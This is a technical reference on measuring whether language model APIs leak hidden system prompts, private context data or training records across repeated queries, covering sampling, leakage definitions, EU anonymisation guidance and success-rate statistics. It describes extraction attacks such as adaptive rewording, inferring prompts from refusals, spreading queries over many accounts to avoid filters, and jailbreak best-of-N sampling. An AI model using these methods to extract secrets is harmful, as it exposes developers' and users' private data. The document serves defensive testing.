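# Testing whether a language model API leaks its hidden prompt, training data or private attributes under repeated queries

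## What an API can give away, and to whom

A language model API lets a program send text to a model on another company's machines and receive text in return. Users usually see only part of what the model works from. A developer may have placed instructions before their text, the model may have received private documents along with the question, and it was trained on records that its maker does not publish. Leakage means that the API's answers depend on one of these secrets in a way that lets an observer learn about it. To test for leakage, a tester sends many queries, with no other access to the system, and measures how much can be learned about the secrets from the answers.

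### How a call works

For each call, the application assembles a context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts as system instructions, conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and the output of tools. The developer supplies the system instructions, or system prompt, and the user does not normally see them.

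Many APIs keep no memory between calls. A developer who follows Anthropic's *Messages examples* resends the full conversation with each new question, so the model receives the system prompt and any private document in the context again. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, since November 2026 developers have been able to try a beta feature that keeps the conversation on the server, where it expires five minutes after the last request. A tester who wants every query to start fresh has to know which arrangement the application uses.

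The model then writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a piece of text about four characters long in English. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, and a short procedure turns the scores into a choice. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, set it out in three steps. The first step converts the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(s_v / T) / Σ_u exp(s_u / T)

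Here s_v is the score of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The second step, called "top-k", keeps the k most probable tokens and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero. The third rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The service then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

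Suppose that at temperature 1 tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and many rarer tokens make up the rest. With k = 2, the service chooses only between A and B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gap between them, giving about 0.69 and 0.31, and raising it to 2 narrows the gap, giving about 0.55 and 0.45. With k = 1, the service always picks A, which is called greedy decoding. A related control, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen sum. Google's *Content generation parameters* uses the same three tokens as its example, where a top-p of 0.5 also leaves only A and B.

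If C is the next word of a secret, it never appears under greedy decoding or with k = 2, however many times someone asks. Without truncation, it appears about once in ten calls. Whether the same model with the same context leaks the secret depends on two settings, which is why Liu and colleagues argue that measurements made at a single setting can understate the risk.

Greedy decoding does not make answers perfectly repeatable either. Google warns that answers still vary slightly at temperature 0. OpenAI introduced a "seed" meant to reproduce an earlier answer, but its API reference page *Create chat completion* now marks the seed as deprecated and does not guarantee determinism.

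### What callers can see and control

A response in OpenAI's format includes the generated text and the number of tokens in the prompt. An application that passes the whole response on to its users reveals the rough length of its hidden prompt, whatever the model writes. On some models, the caller can also request the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, and can make chosen tokens more or less likely by adding a bias to their scores.

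An API that returns probabilities saves a tester from asking the same question hundreds of times to estimate them. Liu and colleagues compared the access that the main providers allowed. Providers have since removed several of the options they compared, according to the providers' own pages from the second half of 2026.

| Provider | Token probabilities in Liu and colleagues' comparison | Sampling control in the same comparison | Token probabilities, late 2026 | Sampling control, late 2026 |
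|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: none; GPT-4: top 20 | GPT-5: no; GPT-4: yes | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol: none; GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna: only with reasoning off | Same split as for probabilities |
| Anthropic | None | Yes | None | Errors on Claude Haiku 5.5; still open on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Google | Top 20 | Yes | Refused on Gemini 2.5, 3 and 3.1, by developers' reports | Deprecated; some models ignore the settings |

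OpenAI's rule depends on reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and the probability options from any request whose effort is not "none", a setting that the two stronger models in the table do not offer. Anthropic's *Class* reference page for message parameters lists top-k and top-p as settings that models released after Claude Opus 4.6 do not accept. Anthropic's release notes nonetheless describe requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 that set them, so a model's name alone may not show whether it accepts them.

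Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on July 21, 2026. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, the service ignores custom values for these parameters on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite without raising an error. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 on these models may wrongly believe that the answers come from greedy decoding.

The evidence on Gemini's token probabilities is thinner and comes from Google's developer forum. In the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user posted the error message that requests had begun to return, and a follow-up reported the same failure on Gemini 2.5. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary noted that Google's newer interface has no option for returning token probabilities, and a reply on the forum described this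 as intended.

Most people who query a model have less access than any row of the table shows. Someone using a chat window on a shop's website sets no parameters and sees only the text that the shop displays. That person, and now paying customers of several leading models, can estimate how probable an answer is only by repeating the query and counting how often the answer appears.

### Three kinds of secret

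An API can leak its system prompt. For example, an airline's chat assistant might have the instruction "offer a voucher first, and a cash refund only if the customer asks twice." Customers and competitors would both like to read that. Nayan and colleagues count it as leakage when someone reconstructs such instructions word for word, nearly so, or only in meaning, from one reply or several combined.

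The second kind of information an API can give away is private data in the model's context. For example, a consultant's assistant program might answer her mail and have access to her calendar, which shows a weekly appointment at an oncology clinic. Anyone who can write to her can then query a model that has this fact in its context. Features that store facts about users for later conversations, such as Memory Bank, described in Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, put more such data into contexts.

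When a shop trains a model further on its old support tickets, a customer's phone number in one of them can end up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The phone number is then there for every user of the model, and editing the prompt will not remove it. The system prompt and the calendar are present only when an application puts them in the context. A tester can therefore compare the model with and without a secret in the context by deleting a line, but doing the same for a training record requires training another model or finding a substitute for one.

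### Extraction and inference

An adversary can get at each of these by extraction or inference. Extraction means getting the model to output the protected text, exactly or nearly. Inference means learning a fact about the secret from answers that do not state it. The consultant's correspondent would extract the calendar entry by persuading the assistant to copy it out. He could also propose thirty different meeting times and infer from the replies that she is never free on Tuesday mornings, although no reply contains a calendar entry. With the support tickets, extraction would produce the phone number, and a typical inference would be that a particular customer's ticket was in the training data.

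Liu and colleagues argue that extraction is not just a more severe form of inference, so a system that is safe against inference may not be safe against extraction. An inference adversary wants to learn something that was uncertain before, while an extraction adversary succeeds as soon as the model produces the protected sequence, even if that sequence was never secret. A model that recites a famous copyrighted novel, for example, reveals nothing unknown but may still do harm. Liu and colleagues also cite experiments in which models gave weak signals to inference attacks but still reproduced training text. The next section covers what this implies for formal definitions of leakage.

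Copying the hidden instructions and inferring them from many replies also call for different defences. Some developers filter out replies that overlap with the instructions. Such a filter can stop a copied sentence, but it can't stop a user from working out an instruction from many replies that don't repeat its wording.

### Why repetition matters

A tester learns little from asking a question once, partly because of the sampling described above. If a phone number comes out once in two thousand calls, a tester who asks twenty times has about a one in a hundred chance of seeing it, and will probably report that the model doesn't leak. An adversary with a script and a modest budget can make enough calls to see it.

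An attacker can also reword each query based on earlier replies, including refusals, and mix these attempts with harmless requests. Nayan and colleagues model such an attacker, who in their example first asks about the assistant's "guidelines" and later for their "precise wording". Neither request looks like an attack on its own. Their defence, AdvGuard, checks each query and also links similar queries within a session into a graph, which a classifier examines for the pattern of a coordinated attempt. When they tested it against two attack programs that adapt to replies, the rate of exact leakage fell to between 0.00 and 0.01.

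Those figures hold for an attacker who stays within one session. The third reason is that many accounts can query at once, and Nayan and colleagues leave such collusion out of their threat model. Providers have begun to label traffic by end user. OpenAI accepts a stable identifier for each user of an application, Anthropic launched user profiles in October 2026, and Google made a similar label generally available that November. Google and Anthropic present theirs as a way to act against one offending customer without cutting off a whole company. But the application supplies the label, so a person with twenty accounts there looks like twenty people. A test that sends every query from one account may therefore meet limits and filters that a patient adversary would avoid.

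### Who is testing

Which tests someone can run depends on what they already know about the secret. Liu and colleagues define extraction relative to a set of protected texts that the defender specifies, so a tester who cannot list those texts cannot score the result.

The provider, the company that runs the model, knows the most about training records. It holds the data and the weights, so it can directly compute the probability of every token in a record and the token's rank by probability among all possible next tokens. It can also train a second model without a given record, though this is expensive. It is in a weaker position than it seems with hidden prompts and private attributes. Its servers process every developer's system prompt, but its staff don't know which sentence the author would mind being revealed.

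A developer who builds on the API wrote the system prompt and chose the documents, so she can score any reply against the original. She can plant a canary, a random string whose reappearance proves leakage. She can also run the same queries with the secret removed, as a negative control, to measure how often the test reports a leak by chance. However, she sees only what the table lists, and she knows nothing about the provider's training data. If she has fine-tuned the model on her own records, a service that Google, for example, sells for Gemini 3.8 Flash, she does know that part of the training data.

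The outsider sees only the model's answers, so if one looks exactly like a system prompt, he may be unable to tell whether the model copied it or made it up. He does better with records he already has, such as his own emails, because he can test whether the model was trained on them. He can also open a developer account, write his own system prompt and try to extract it. That shows how readily the model reveals prompts in general, but not whether the airline's assistant would reveal the airline's prompt.

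Tests for all three kinds of secret follow the same steps. The tester first defines leakage, since counting copied sentences and counting correct guesses about a diagnosis require different queries. They then plan how many queries to send, from how many sessions and accounts, and whether later questions may depend on earlier answers. Next, they check that the API behaves as the plan assumes, because if it silently ignores the temperature setting, for example, all later results may be invalid. Finally, they run the test that fits the secret and report the result, the settings, and how much access the adversary had.

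## Choosing a definition of leakage

A tester has to choose a definition of leakage before sending any queries, because two testers with different definitions can read the same answers from an API and disagree about whether it leaks. One may look for sentences copied from the hidden prompt and find none, while the other edits a line of the prompt, sees the answers change, and reports a leak.

Most formal definitions belong to one of two families, and a system can satisfy a definition from one family while failing one from the other. Indistinguishability definitions limit how well an adversary can tell from the answers which of two secrets the system holds. Inextractability definitions limit how easily an adversary can make the model output a protected text.

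### The game behind indistinguishability

Cryptographers define indistinguishability through a game between a challenger, who holds the secret, and an adversary, who wants to learn about it:

1. The challenger flips a fair coin and hides the result, a bit b that is 0 or 1.
2. The challenger sets up the system with one secret if b is 0 and with another if b is 1.
3. The adversary sends up to q queries and reads the answers. Some versions let each query depend on earlier answers.
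4. The adversary guesses b.

An adversary who ignores the answers guesses right half the time. The advantage rescales the success rate so that this blind guess scores 0 and a perfect guesser scores 1:

advantage = 2 × Pr(guess = b) − 1

An adversary who guesses b correctly 73% of the time therefore has an advantage of 0.46. If b = 1 means that the secret is present, the advantage also equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so an adversary who flags 60% of the cases with the secret and 14% of those without it also scores 0.46. The system counts as indistinguishable if no adversary allowed by the rules gets more than a small advantage.

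### Training records and differential privacy

In the membership game, the secret is whether a particular record was in the training data. In Liu and colleagues' version, the challenger draws a training set and two more records from the same source, uses the coin to choose which of the two to add to the set, and trains a model on it. The adversary receives the model and one of the two records, and guesses whether that record was added.

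Differential privacy uses a stricter version, in which the adversary chooses the rest of the training set and both candidate records, then inspects the trained model's weights. An average over randomly drawn records can hide a few badly exposed ones, such as a support ticket with a very unusual name, but an adversary who chooses the records will choose those.

The formal condition covers every possible choice. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results,

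Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0 and δ = 0, every result is exactly as likely with the record as without it. With ε = 1, one record can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely, and with ε = 8, almost 3,000 times. δ is a small allowance for cases that exceed the e^ε limit. In the game, the adversary's advantage can be at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). For ε = 1 and δ = 0 that is 0.46, which matches the adversary above who guesses correctly 73% of the time. Someone who can only query the API has less information than someone with the weights, so the limit applies to them too, however many queries they send.

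The inequality also means that the odds an adversary gives to one possibility over another can change by a factor of at most e^ε, which *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018) derives from Bayes' rule.

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) is useful for converting ε into percentages. In one of its examples, where ε is about 1.8, an adversary who starts out 29% sure of something can end up at most 71% sure. Under the same limit, someone who was already 99% sure can reach about 99.8%, since differential privacy does not reduce the certainty people already had.

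The limit also covers only one record at a time. Liu and colleagues note that for language models a "record" is often a text fragment. A customer who wrote fifty support tickets may have fifty or more records in the training data. Fifty records together can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^(50ε), so an ε of 0.1, which looks strict, allows a factor of about 148 for that customer.

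### The same game with two hidden prompts

Cryptographers test a cipher with a game in which an adversary submits two messages of equal length, a challenger encrypts one, and the adversary guesses which one from the ciphertext. This game is easy to adapt to an API. The adversary names two system prompts, the challenger installs one, and the adversary sends queries and guesses which.

A useful system always fails this version, because its prompt is meant to change its answers. Suppose one prompt tells the airline's assistant to offer a voucher first, and the other tells it to offer cash straight away. The adversary asks for a refund. If the assistant offers a voucher first in 95% of calls under one prompt and 5% under the other, a single question gives the adversary an advantage of 0.90. The developer wrote the instruction to produce this difference, so the advantage is not a sign of a fault.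 The advantage would be zero only if the answers to every possible query were equally likely under both prompts, and then the developer would have no reason to prefer either prompt.

An API's answers have to be useful to the same person from whom the developer is hiding the prompt, whereas a cipher's output only has to be useful to someone with the key. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) concludes that a system prompt is perfectly private only if the model never receives it. The paper still uses the answers of a model without the prompt as a baseline, and measures how far real answers differ from that baseline.

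A definition of leakage should keep indistinguishability, because counting copied sentences misses some leaks. Jiang and colleagues describe a service that refuses to answer whenever its reply would reveal the prompt. An attacker can guess the prompt, ask the model to repeat the guess, and learn from a refusal that the guess was close, even though no sentence of the prompt ever appears in a reply. PromptKeeper, the defence Jiang and colleagues propose, instead generates a new answer from a harmless dummy prompt of similar length, so the attacker sees an ordinary reply. A good definition should count the refusal as a leak but ignore the behaviour that the developer wants.

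### Three repairs

One fix is to restrict which pairs of prompts the adversary may choose. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) does this for a different setting, in which users hide information from the model's provider. Its system replaces sensitive items in a user's prompt, such as card numbers and salaries, before the user sends it. An adversary who could submit two prompts with different structures would immediately tell the cleaned versions apart. The paper's game therefore includes a leakage function L, which returns everything about a prompt that the system may reveal, and the challenger rejects any pair for which L gives different results. If the system blacks out sensitive items, L turns "My age is 26" into "My age is []". If it encrypts them, L might also return their length.

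A developer can do the same for a hidden prompt. The airline's L might return the refund policy as customers experience it, plus the assistant's language and tone. The adversary could then try to tell apart two prompts that name different suppliers. The simplest valid pair is two prompts that differ only in a canary.

The difficulty is now in specifying L. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues can compute theirs from the text of the prompt, but nobody can compute exactly what behaviour a sentence in a system prompt will cause. The developer therefore has to list the permitted behaviour by hand, and anything listed by mistake goes untested. Some secrets can't be kept because the permitted behaviour reveals them. If the prompt sets a maximum voucher of $200, customers who haggle will find the maximum, and the developer can only decide whether to accept that.

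Another repair is to test whether one protected fact leaks and ignore everything else. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) calls such a fact a predicate, meaning a yes-or-no property of the context, such as whether a user's stored memories mention a health condition. The challenger draws a context at random. The adversary sends k prompts, reads the k answers and guesses whether the predicate is true. The assistant may behave very differently from one context to another, as long as its answers don't help the adversary guess the predicate.

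The hidden bit in this game need not be a fair coin. If one user in ten has the condition, an adversary who always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. A more general form of the advantage, which Liu and colleagues use, corrects for this:

advantage = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

Here p1 is the adversary's success rate and p0 is the success rate of the best blind guess. An adversary who is right 92% of the time has an advantage of only 0.2. With a fair coin, this formula gives the same result as the earlier one.

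Fairoze and colleagues assume an adversary who sees only sampled text but knows the model and the kind of context it works with. The adversary can therefore write contexts with and without the protected fact and study how the answers differ before querying the victim. They don't need the victim's exact system prompt. For secret numbers, they need to know how many digits there are, and the developer must have told the model which value to protect. Under these assumptions, the adversary can succeed even when the model refuses to state the secret, as a later section describes.

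This fix protects only facts that someone thought to name. An assistant that passes a test on "has cancer" may still reveal "is at the oncology clinic every Tuesday", from which a reader could infer much the same thing.

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) limits the adversary instead. It tests whether a small "student" model, trained on a larger "teacher" model's answers, can be distinguished from the teacher, but the game works just as well with two prompts in place of two models. The definition has four parameters, (ε, q, t, A), and holds if no adversary in the class A, with at most q queries and a computing budget of t, gets an advantage above ε on a stated distribution of prompts. This ε is different from the ε of differential privacy. Hasan measures advantage as the distance between the success rate and one half, so 60% correct counts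 as 0.10 there and 0.20 on the scale used here.

Limiting the queries does not help the airline, since one question is enough to tell its two prompts apart, but it does force testers to say how hard they tried. In practice they try a few adversaries and report the best result, and somebody else may build a better adversary. The measure they choose also matters. In Hasan's experiment with models from the Qwen family, training raised the similarity in meaning between the student's answers and the teacher's from 0.788 to 0.862. A judge model comparing pairs of answers could still sometimes pick out the teacher, though its advantage fell from 0.158 to 0.081.

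The repairs work best together. A developer might report: "We tried six attack programs, each with up to 10,000 queries. None identified which of two supplier names was in the prompt with an advantage above 0.05." This report specifies the protected fact and the adversary's budget, and it compares prompts that differ only in that fact.

### Indistinguishable text can still come out

None of these repairs measures how easily the model outputs a protected text. In Liu and colleagues' extraction game, the adversary receives the beginning of a training text, queries the API, and wins if the model produces the rest. This game has no blind-guessing baseline to subtract, so safety against inference does not imply safety against extraction. Liu and colleagues argue that a limit on extraction does not limit distinguishing either.

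Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its emails under the strictest possible differential privacy, with ε = 0 and δ = 0, so that no single email affects the result. One email ends with "Please let me know if you have any questions." A model not trained on this email may still write that ending four times out of ten when given the lines before it. This probability is the prior, p0, and differential privacy does not limit it. In the calculations in *From Mean to Extreme* (2024), the worst-case success rate of reconstruction attacks likewise falls towards the prior, not zero, as training noise increases.

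Liu and colleagues found this in real models. Some texts from outside the training data were easy to extract, both from a model they fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron and from a larger pre-trained model. Fine-tuning with differential privacy at several values of ε reduced extraction, but lowering ε did not cut it by several orders of magnitude, especially for sequences of only ten tokens.

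A model that reproduces a polite closing line from its fine-tuning data has leaked nothing if it would have written the line anyway. This reasoning is less convincing for a private letter that also appears in the base model's public training data. Fine-tuning with ε = 0 adds no risk, but anyone who queries the API can still obtain the letter.

Conversely, a rare text can be hard to extract even when training on it has made it much more probable. Suppose a long record has a probability of 10^-12 under a model trained without it and 10^-8 under a model trained with it. Differential privacy with δ = 0 allows this 10,000-fold increase only if ε is at least 9.2. Someone who can compare the model's probabilities with those of a similar model will notice the increase immediately. But an adversary sampling from the model would need 100 million attempts on average to extract the record, which would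 cost $100,000 at a tenth of a cent per call.

This example depends on access to probabilities. An observer who sees only text would need a very large number of calls to notice the change in that record's probability. The consultant's calendar is a better example for that observer, because her correspondent can infer that she is busy on Tuesdays without extracting the calendar entry.

The same distinction may explain why studies disagree about whether membership tests predict extraction. Some membership tests measure how probable the model considers a text. Others, which Liu and colleagues call calibrated, correct for how predictable the text was to begin with, for example by comparing the model with a reference model. In their experiments, the uncorrected tests predicted extraction better, because extraction also depends on the absolute probability the model gives the text.

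### What the published proof establishes

Liu and colleagues also give a formal proof, which is weaker than these examples. It uses a limit on reconstruction from *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025). If training satisfies differential privacy, the probability p1 that a particular guess reproduces a training record is limited by

p1 ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p0) + δ

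where p0 is the chance that the same guess would match a record drawn afresh from the same source. For ε = 1, p0 = 0.4 and δ = 0, this is 2.718 / (1.718 + 2.5), or 0.64. The older and simpler limit of e^ε × p0 gives 1.09, which is no limit at all.

The newer limit uses the prior p0 of the particular guess, whereas some earlier limits used the prior of the most predictable record in the data. If a mailbox contains one stock phrase that is easy to guess and one phone number with a prior of one in a billion, the stock phrase determines the earlier kind of limit, and recovering the phone number would not violate it. The newer limit for the phone number at ε = 1 is about three in a billion, so recovering it would be strong evidence that the claimed ε is wrong.

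The table compares the limits on distinguishing and on reproducing a text, with δ = 0.

| ε | Highest distinguishing advantage | Highest chance of reproducing a text with p0 = 0.4 | The same with p0 = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.0000027 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.0000074 |
| 8 | 0.9993 | 0.9995 | 0.003 |

The limit on reproduction is higher than the limit on distinguishing for a predictable text and far lower for a rare one. Liu and colleagues show that the two limits cross at a text probability of p0 = (e^ε − 1)/(3e^ε − 1), which is 0.24 for ε = 1 and never more than one third. They take this as proof that neither property implies the other.

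However, the proof compares two upper limits, so it doesn't show that any model reaches p1 = 0.64. The two columns also use different scales, because the advantage subtracts the blind guess and p1 does not. Rescaling p1 = 0.64 in the same way gives a gain of 0.41, which is below 0.46, so the excess in this example comes entirely from counting the prior. The case for keeping the two properties apart therefore depends on the direct examples, which don't have these weaknesses.

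### Counting the cost of extraction

Liu and colleagues define (l,b)-inextractability to measure extraction directly. An API is (l,b)-inextractable for a protected set of texts if an adversary needs, on average, at least 2^b independent attempts to make it output any sequence of l or more tokens from the set. A larger b means better protection, unlike ε in differential privacy, where smaller is better.

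Let p* be the highest probability with which a single attempt can extract any of the protected sequences. The average number of attempts is then 1/p*, so

b = −log2 p*

If the easiest item to extract is the phone number that comes out once in 2,000 calls, b is about 11. If greedy decoding reproduces any protected sequence, b is 0. Extracting the phone number takes 2,000 calls on average, but an adversary who makes 2,000 calls succeeds only about 63% of the time and needs about 9,200 to be 99% sure of success.

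The definition borrows from cryptography, where a scheme has b-bit security if every attack that takes n steps and succeeds with probability p satisfies n/p ≥ 2^b. Counting each API call as one step, a single call for the phone number gives a ratio of 1/(1/2,000), or 2,000. For 2,000 calls, the ratio is 2,000/0.63, or about 3,200. Extra calls raise the chance of success but never lower the ratio, so one number is enough to describe the protection. The next section shows why clever follow-up questions don't lower it either. Cryptographers would consider the 27 bits of the 10^-8 record far too weak for a cipher, because a computer can try that many keys very quickly, but 27 bits gives more protection against an adversary who has to pay for each API call.

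The number b is also a min-entropy, which measures how hard a secret is to guess for someone who makes the best possible guess. A random ten-digit phone number has a min-entropy of about 33 bits. If querying the model reduces this to 11 bits, the model has leaked 22. This calculation is simple for random digits, but for ordinary prose a tester first has to estimate how predictable the text was without the model. Liu and colleagues warn that such estimates rest on strong assumptions.

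The definition has limits that a tester should state with the result:

- The protected set is only as good as the list. A text that nobody put on it does not count.
- The easiest sequence determines b. One boilerplate sentence can bring a whole archive down to 0.
- An adversary who is happy with any protected sequence may need far fewer attempts. With a million sequences and b = 30, the guarantee can fall to about 10 bits.
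- Only exact copies count. Liu and colleagues extend the measure to near copies, but under an additional assumption about how similar texts behave.

### Matching the definition to the question

For a secret prompt, the developer should first separate its wording from its effects, because some effects can't be hidden. Customers who ask for refunds, for example, will learn the refund policy. If competitors must not get the text, she can treat the prompt's sentences as the protected set and measure how much effort it takes to extract them. Liu and colleagues wrote their definition for training data, but the same calculation applies to prompts. If one fact in the prompt must stay secret, such as a supplier's name, she should use the predicate game or a pair of prompts with equal permitted leakage.

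For copied text, such as a publisher's books, (l,b)-inextractability fits best, because the publisher is harmed when the model outputs the text, however much that output depends on any one training record. The tester has to choose the length l to suit the text. A phone number needs a short l, but a paragraph of a novel needs a longer one because short phrases can appear by chance. If the publisher instead wants to show that the company trained on its books, that is a membership question.

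A company may also claim that its model contains no personal data and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore does not apply to the model. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must pose an insignificant likelihood, for every person in the training data, both that someone extracts personal data directly from it and that someone obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not.

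The EDPB uses "extraction" differently from the rest of this reference, to include deducing data from the model itself with little or no use of queries. An API test therefore addresses only the second condition, and the opinion tells authorities to consider direct access to the model as well. The second condition covers more than copied text, since answers must not relate to the people in the training data. Authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

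The opinion relied on criteria from 2014, which the Board has since proposed to update in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The consultation on the draft ran until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft has three criteria. No Record Isolation means that the data contain no unique combination of attributes belonging to one person. No Linkage concerns matching the data with other data about the same person. No Inference, which matters most for an API, rules out conclusions that concern an identifiable person, could affect their rights or interests, and could not come from general knowledge or information about the population at large.

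To check the last point, the draft suggests comparing what someone can infer from two versions of the data, one produced with the person's records and one without. If an inference about John Smith works equally well from both, it does not come from his data. Differential privacy makes a similar comparison, but the draft removes everything about John Smith, while a differential privacy guarantee may cover only one of his fifty records. The draft also requires the inference to be accurate and reliable enough for someone to treat him differently, rather than setting a numerical limit like ε.

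The draft therefore disregards the prior, though a publisher would want to count it. If a model infers that Connor probably likes green because most people do, that is not a violation, even if the inference is correct. If a model reveals that Alex belongs to a rowing club because his record was in the training data, that may well be a violation. When a model fails a criterion, the provider can still show by further analysis that nobody is identifiable.

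Whether a model counts as anonymous can also depend on the observer. The law firm Sidley's summary *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the draft follows EDPS v SRB, a ruling of the EU's top court. The test is now whether a particular party could realistically identify the person, using means it would reasonably use. The same model may therefore be anonymous for a customer with a chat window but not for an employee with the weights, so an API test needs to state which observer it represents.

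## How leakage adds up over repeated queries

An attacker with only chat access can still query the model repeatedly. If the answers are independent, a short formula gives the chance that a secret leaks within any given number of queries. The formula can greatly underestimate that chance if earlier answers help the attacker choose later queries, and greatly overestimate it if the answers mostly repeat one another.

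### Repeating the best attempt

Suppose one call extracts a secret with probability p. The call fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent calls all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(leak within n calls) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−np), which depends only on np. The chance is about 63% when np is 1 and 95% when np is 3. For the phone number that comes out once in 2,000 calls, reaching a 95% chance takes about 6,000 calls.

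Liu and colleagues prove that no strategy, including rewording each query in response to earlier replies, beats independently repeating the best single attempt. Let p* be the highest probability with which any single attempt can succeed, and let q_j be the probability that attempt j succeeds, given everything that happened before it. Whatever the adversary does, q_j is at most p*, so each attempt fails with probability at least 1 − p*, and all n fail with probability at least (1 − p*)^n. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore at most 1 − (1 − p*)^n. An adversary who repeats the best attempt n times independently reaches this limit.

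The proof depends on q_j never exceeding p*, so p* must be the highest success probability after any history, not only at the start. Liu and colleagues' setting meets this condition. Their imagined adversary already knows the whole protected text and picks the prompt and sampling settings most likely to reproduce it, so it learns nothing from failed attempts.

Most testers instead run an attack with no prior information, measure how often the first try works, and call that rate p.

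### When one answer helps with the next

Suppose an assistant has a customer's nine-digit account number in its context and tells anyone whether their guess is right. The first guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, and an adversary who can only guess the whole number may need up to a billion tries.

The assistant might also reveal how many leading digits of a guess are correct. For example, it could reply "that doesn't match our records" when the first digit is wrong and "please check the remaining digits" when it is right, and do the same for each later digit. The adversary would then need at most ten tries per digit, or 90 in total, to be certain of success. With p = 10^-9 and n = 90, the formula gives a success rate of only about nine in a hundred million.

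The theorem still holds, but its limit is of no use to the tester here. Once the adversary knows eight digits and has ruled out nine values for the last, the next attempt must succeed, so p* is 1 and the limit is 100%. A p measured on the first try is safe to extrapolate only if a failed attempt reveals nothing about the secret. Otherwise the tester has to run the whole adaptive attack many times and report how many queries it took.

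The tester also has to decide what counts as a leak in such an attack. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026), which studies conversations with models that look up documents before answering, counts each disclosed item once and ignores whatever the attacker supplied. In its example, the attacker's first message contains an email address, which the model repeats. The model reveals a second email address at turn 2 and again at turn 5, and a phone number at turn 7. Counting every disclosure gives four in ten turns, but the attacker has learned only the second address and the phone number.

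### When queries repeat one another

The opposite mistake is to treat answers as independent attempts when they mostly repeat one another. Suppose a tester finds that 1% of answers leak, averaged over everything they tried. The chance that 100 repeated queries leak depends on where the 1% comes from:

- Every query may leak 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance is then 63%.
- The rate may vary between prompts, so that most almost never leak and a few leak often. With one plausible kind of variation, the chance is about 22%.
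- One secret in a hundred may always leak, and the rest never. The chance is then 1%, however often the adversary asks.

The middle figure uses a model from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that each prompt has its own fixed success rate and that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, set the average rate at α/(α + β), so Beta(0.1, 9.9) has an average of 1%. The chance that N attempts with one prompt all fail is

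P(no leak in N) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The same quantity is easier to follow as a product of N fractions, which for Beta(0.1, 9.9) begins 9.9/10 × 10.9/11 × 11.9/12. Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all earlier ones did. The first attempt leaks with probability 1%. After 90 failures, the next attempt leaks with probability only 0.1%, because a prompt that has failed 90 times is probably one of the resistant ones.

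| Queries | Independent, 1% each | Rates vary as Beta(0.1, 9.9) | One secret in 100 always leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 1% |

If the rates differ between prompts, an adversary who sends 100 different prompts once each still has a 63% chance of a leak, so varying the wording helps. If the rates differ between secrets, for example because one developer in a hundred wrote a prompt that the model recites to anybody, rewording doesn't help. A tester can't tell which case applies from the average leak rate alone.

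Feng and colleagues tested their prediction method on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model write harmful content that it would normally refuse to produce. They used 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two target models and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted what share of the requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which put each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^n, was off by 12.0 points.

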